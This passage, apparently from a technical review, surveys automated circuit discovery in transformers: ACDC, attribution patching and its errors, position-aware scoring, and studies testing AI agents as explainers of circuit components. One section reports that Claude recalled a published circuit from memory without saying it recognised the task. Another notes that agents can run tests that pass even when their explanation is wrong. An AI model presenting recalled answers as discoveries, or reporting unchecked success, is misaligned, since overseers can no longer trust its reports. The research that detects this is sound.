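The docstring circuit is easy to recover with any of these settings. For the other two, a reasonable-looking change to the settings makes the search little better than guessing. Trying to match the full model's logit difference instead was unstable. In one run on the name task, the shrinking circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the full model's was 3.55.

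These figures measure agreement with the hand-found circuits, which the team warns probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones. A researcher using ACDC on a new task would have no known circuit to compare with, and would have to choose the settings without knowing which ones worked.

### Estimating every connection at once

ACDC saves human effort but not computing. If it tests each of 32,000 connections on 200 pairs of prompts, it needs about 6.4 million runs, by the same kind of estimate as before. Attribution patching replaces nearly all of these runs with a calculation. It runs the model on both prompts and then computes gradients, which give the rate at which the score changes as each activation changes. The effect of patching a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is then approximately:

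$$\text{effect} \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v M$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and counterfactual prompts, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the score $M$ with respect to the input of $v$. Estimating every connection in the model takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, so 200 pairs take about 600 passes.

The formula is less accurate than actual patching because it assumes that the score changes linearly between the two prompts. In the toy model that illustrated path patching, head A writes 1, head B doubles it, and the MLP M writes the amount by which their sum exceeds 1. The logit difference is 5, and patching A to 0 removes all of it. Near the original values, however, a small change in A changes the logit difference six times as much (1 through A itself, 2 through B and 3 through M). The formula therefore predicts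 a fall of 6, because it ignores that M's output cannot fall below 0. The error is larger when starting from the counterfactual prompt. M is inactive there, so its gradient is 0, and the formula predicts that restoring A will add only 3 instead of 5.

Fast estimates can give misleading rankings, so a sensible compromise is to use them to choose candidates and then patch those candidates exactly. The search that extended the indirect-object circuit to cover the model's mistakes used this method.

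Many automated methods also lose the information about token position that the manual studies had. Wang and colleagues assigned each head to a position, whereas automated methods commonly add up a connection's scores over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out two resulting errors. A connection that helps at one position and hurts at another can get a total near zero, although it matters at both. A connection with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. On the name task in GPT-2 small, avoiding the first error changed about 17% of the top 1% of connections, whereas using different prompts changed 4%. Avoiding the second error had about the same effect as avoiding the first.

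Their version scores each connection separately at each position, including those through which a head at one token reads from another. On the greater-than task, its circuits were as faithful as the older method's but had orders of magnitude fewer connections.

Keeping positions separate is harder when prompts differ in length, because the fifth token may be a noun in one prompt and a verb in the next. Dividing every prompt into labelled spans solves this, because "war" and "Black Plague" can then both count as the subject. But it brings back some manual work, since somebody has to define the labels and apply them to each prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues had a language model do both, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from labels people designed.

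To avoid building a new analysis for every task, *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to pick heads from the 144 in GPT-2 small. A zero ablation after each choice determines the agent's reward. Using zero ablation may affect which heads the agent finds.

### AI agents as explainers

ACDC and attribution patching produce a list of connections but don't identify each component's role, such as a head copying names or an MLP favouring later years. Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI agents can work out these roles once the circuit is known.

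In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of components in six published circuits and 20 prompts for each task. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments, and revised the hypotheses based on the results. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 matched the agent's explanations to those in the original papers.

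The agent's explanations came fairly close to the human ones but did not consistently match them. A simpler system, which wrote its explanation in one go from the results of a fixed set of experiments, did about as well. The agent did design sensible tests, such as a prompt in which one person writes a letter and the other reads it, to see what a head does when both people act. These tests did not count in the comparison with published answers.

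The more serious doubt is whether Claude worked out the answers or recalled them. When the researchers asked it about the name circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles largely correctly, though it wrongly included 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate-token heads. During the analysis, Claude never said that it recognised the task, and it mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so the researchers could easily have missed the problem without this test.

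To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance held up until about 70% of the mixture was noise, then dropped sharply. Noise would not have affected an agent working only from memory, so this agent clearly used the experimental results. The stable performance at lower noise levels is harder to interpret, since the agent may have seen the pattern through the noise or filled the gaps from memory.

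Some of the human labels that the agent failed to reproduce were themselves doubtful. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label could still describe what the head does on the name prompts, but it doesn't describe the head well in general. They found similar problems with several heads in the circuit for objects in boxes.

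### Testing agents on circuits with known answers

To keep agents from relying on remembered answers, Khan and colleagues used circuits that nobody had published as findings. They used 84 small transformers, each trained to follow a known program, such as one that counts or sorts tokens. Because the program fixes what each part should do, the researchers could label all 163 components without relying on anyone's interpretation. They left out two models for the name task because agents might remember the answer.

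Their agent, HyVE, examines a component, proposes a role, writes code to test it by ablation or patching, and starts again if the test refutes the idea. Finally, it assigns one of five role labels and writes a short description. The table shows the results with four language models running the agent.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
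| Right role label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role-label scores look better than they are, because the most common label applies to 72 of the 163 components and an agent that always chose it would score 44%. Describing what a component does in its particular task is a harder test, and no model scored above 0.59 on it. The circuits also have only two components on average.

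The stronger models' first hypotheses usually fitted their observations. Agents failed later, when they planned incomplete tests, wrote code that crashed, or finished without settling on a hypothesis. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed to run.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on the circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it explained 8 of the 10 components correctly, including the backup heads. With GPT-5.4, it got 6 right and 3 partly right. This test is more realistic because Llama learned the mechanism from ordinary training. But a paper on this circuit had appeared in 2025, so memory of it could have helped here too. Newer models may do better than the ones in either study.

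### What people still have to do

Search is now the most automated step. Agents can write good first drafts of explanations, but people still have to check whether the explanations are true. Khan and colleagues regard reliable validation as the main remaining obstacle, and their results support this. An agent can run a test that would have passed even if its explanation were wrong, so a reported success doesn't show that the explanation is right.

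An agent's answers about a new circuit can't be checked against published ones, because there are none. Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the query and key matrices of two heads, then separately the value and output matrices, and use the changes in the output to measure how different the heads are. They then score each grouping from −1 to 1 by how well it puts similar heads together. The human groups for the name circuit in GPT-2 small scored 0.21 and random groups −0.28. The agent's groups averaged 0.03, with large differences between runs.

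The check can help a researcher choose the best of several runs. However, the human-made groups for the colour task scored only 0.02, so either that grouping is loose or the check misses what the heads have in common. The check also evaluates only how heads are grouped, so an agent could group them perfectly and still wrongly describe what they do.

People also still make most of the choices at the start. They pick the behaviour and the kind of counterfactual, and in both agent studies they gave the agents a finished circuit. These choices are hard to automate because a poor choice doesn't produce an obvious error. The docstring team had to notice that its first prompts allowed several methods, and the name team had to notice that its averages kept the wrong information. An automated search would have returned a circuit despite either problem.
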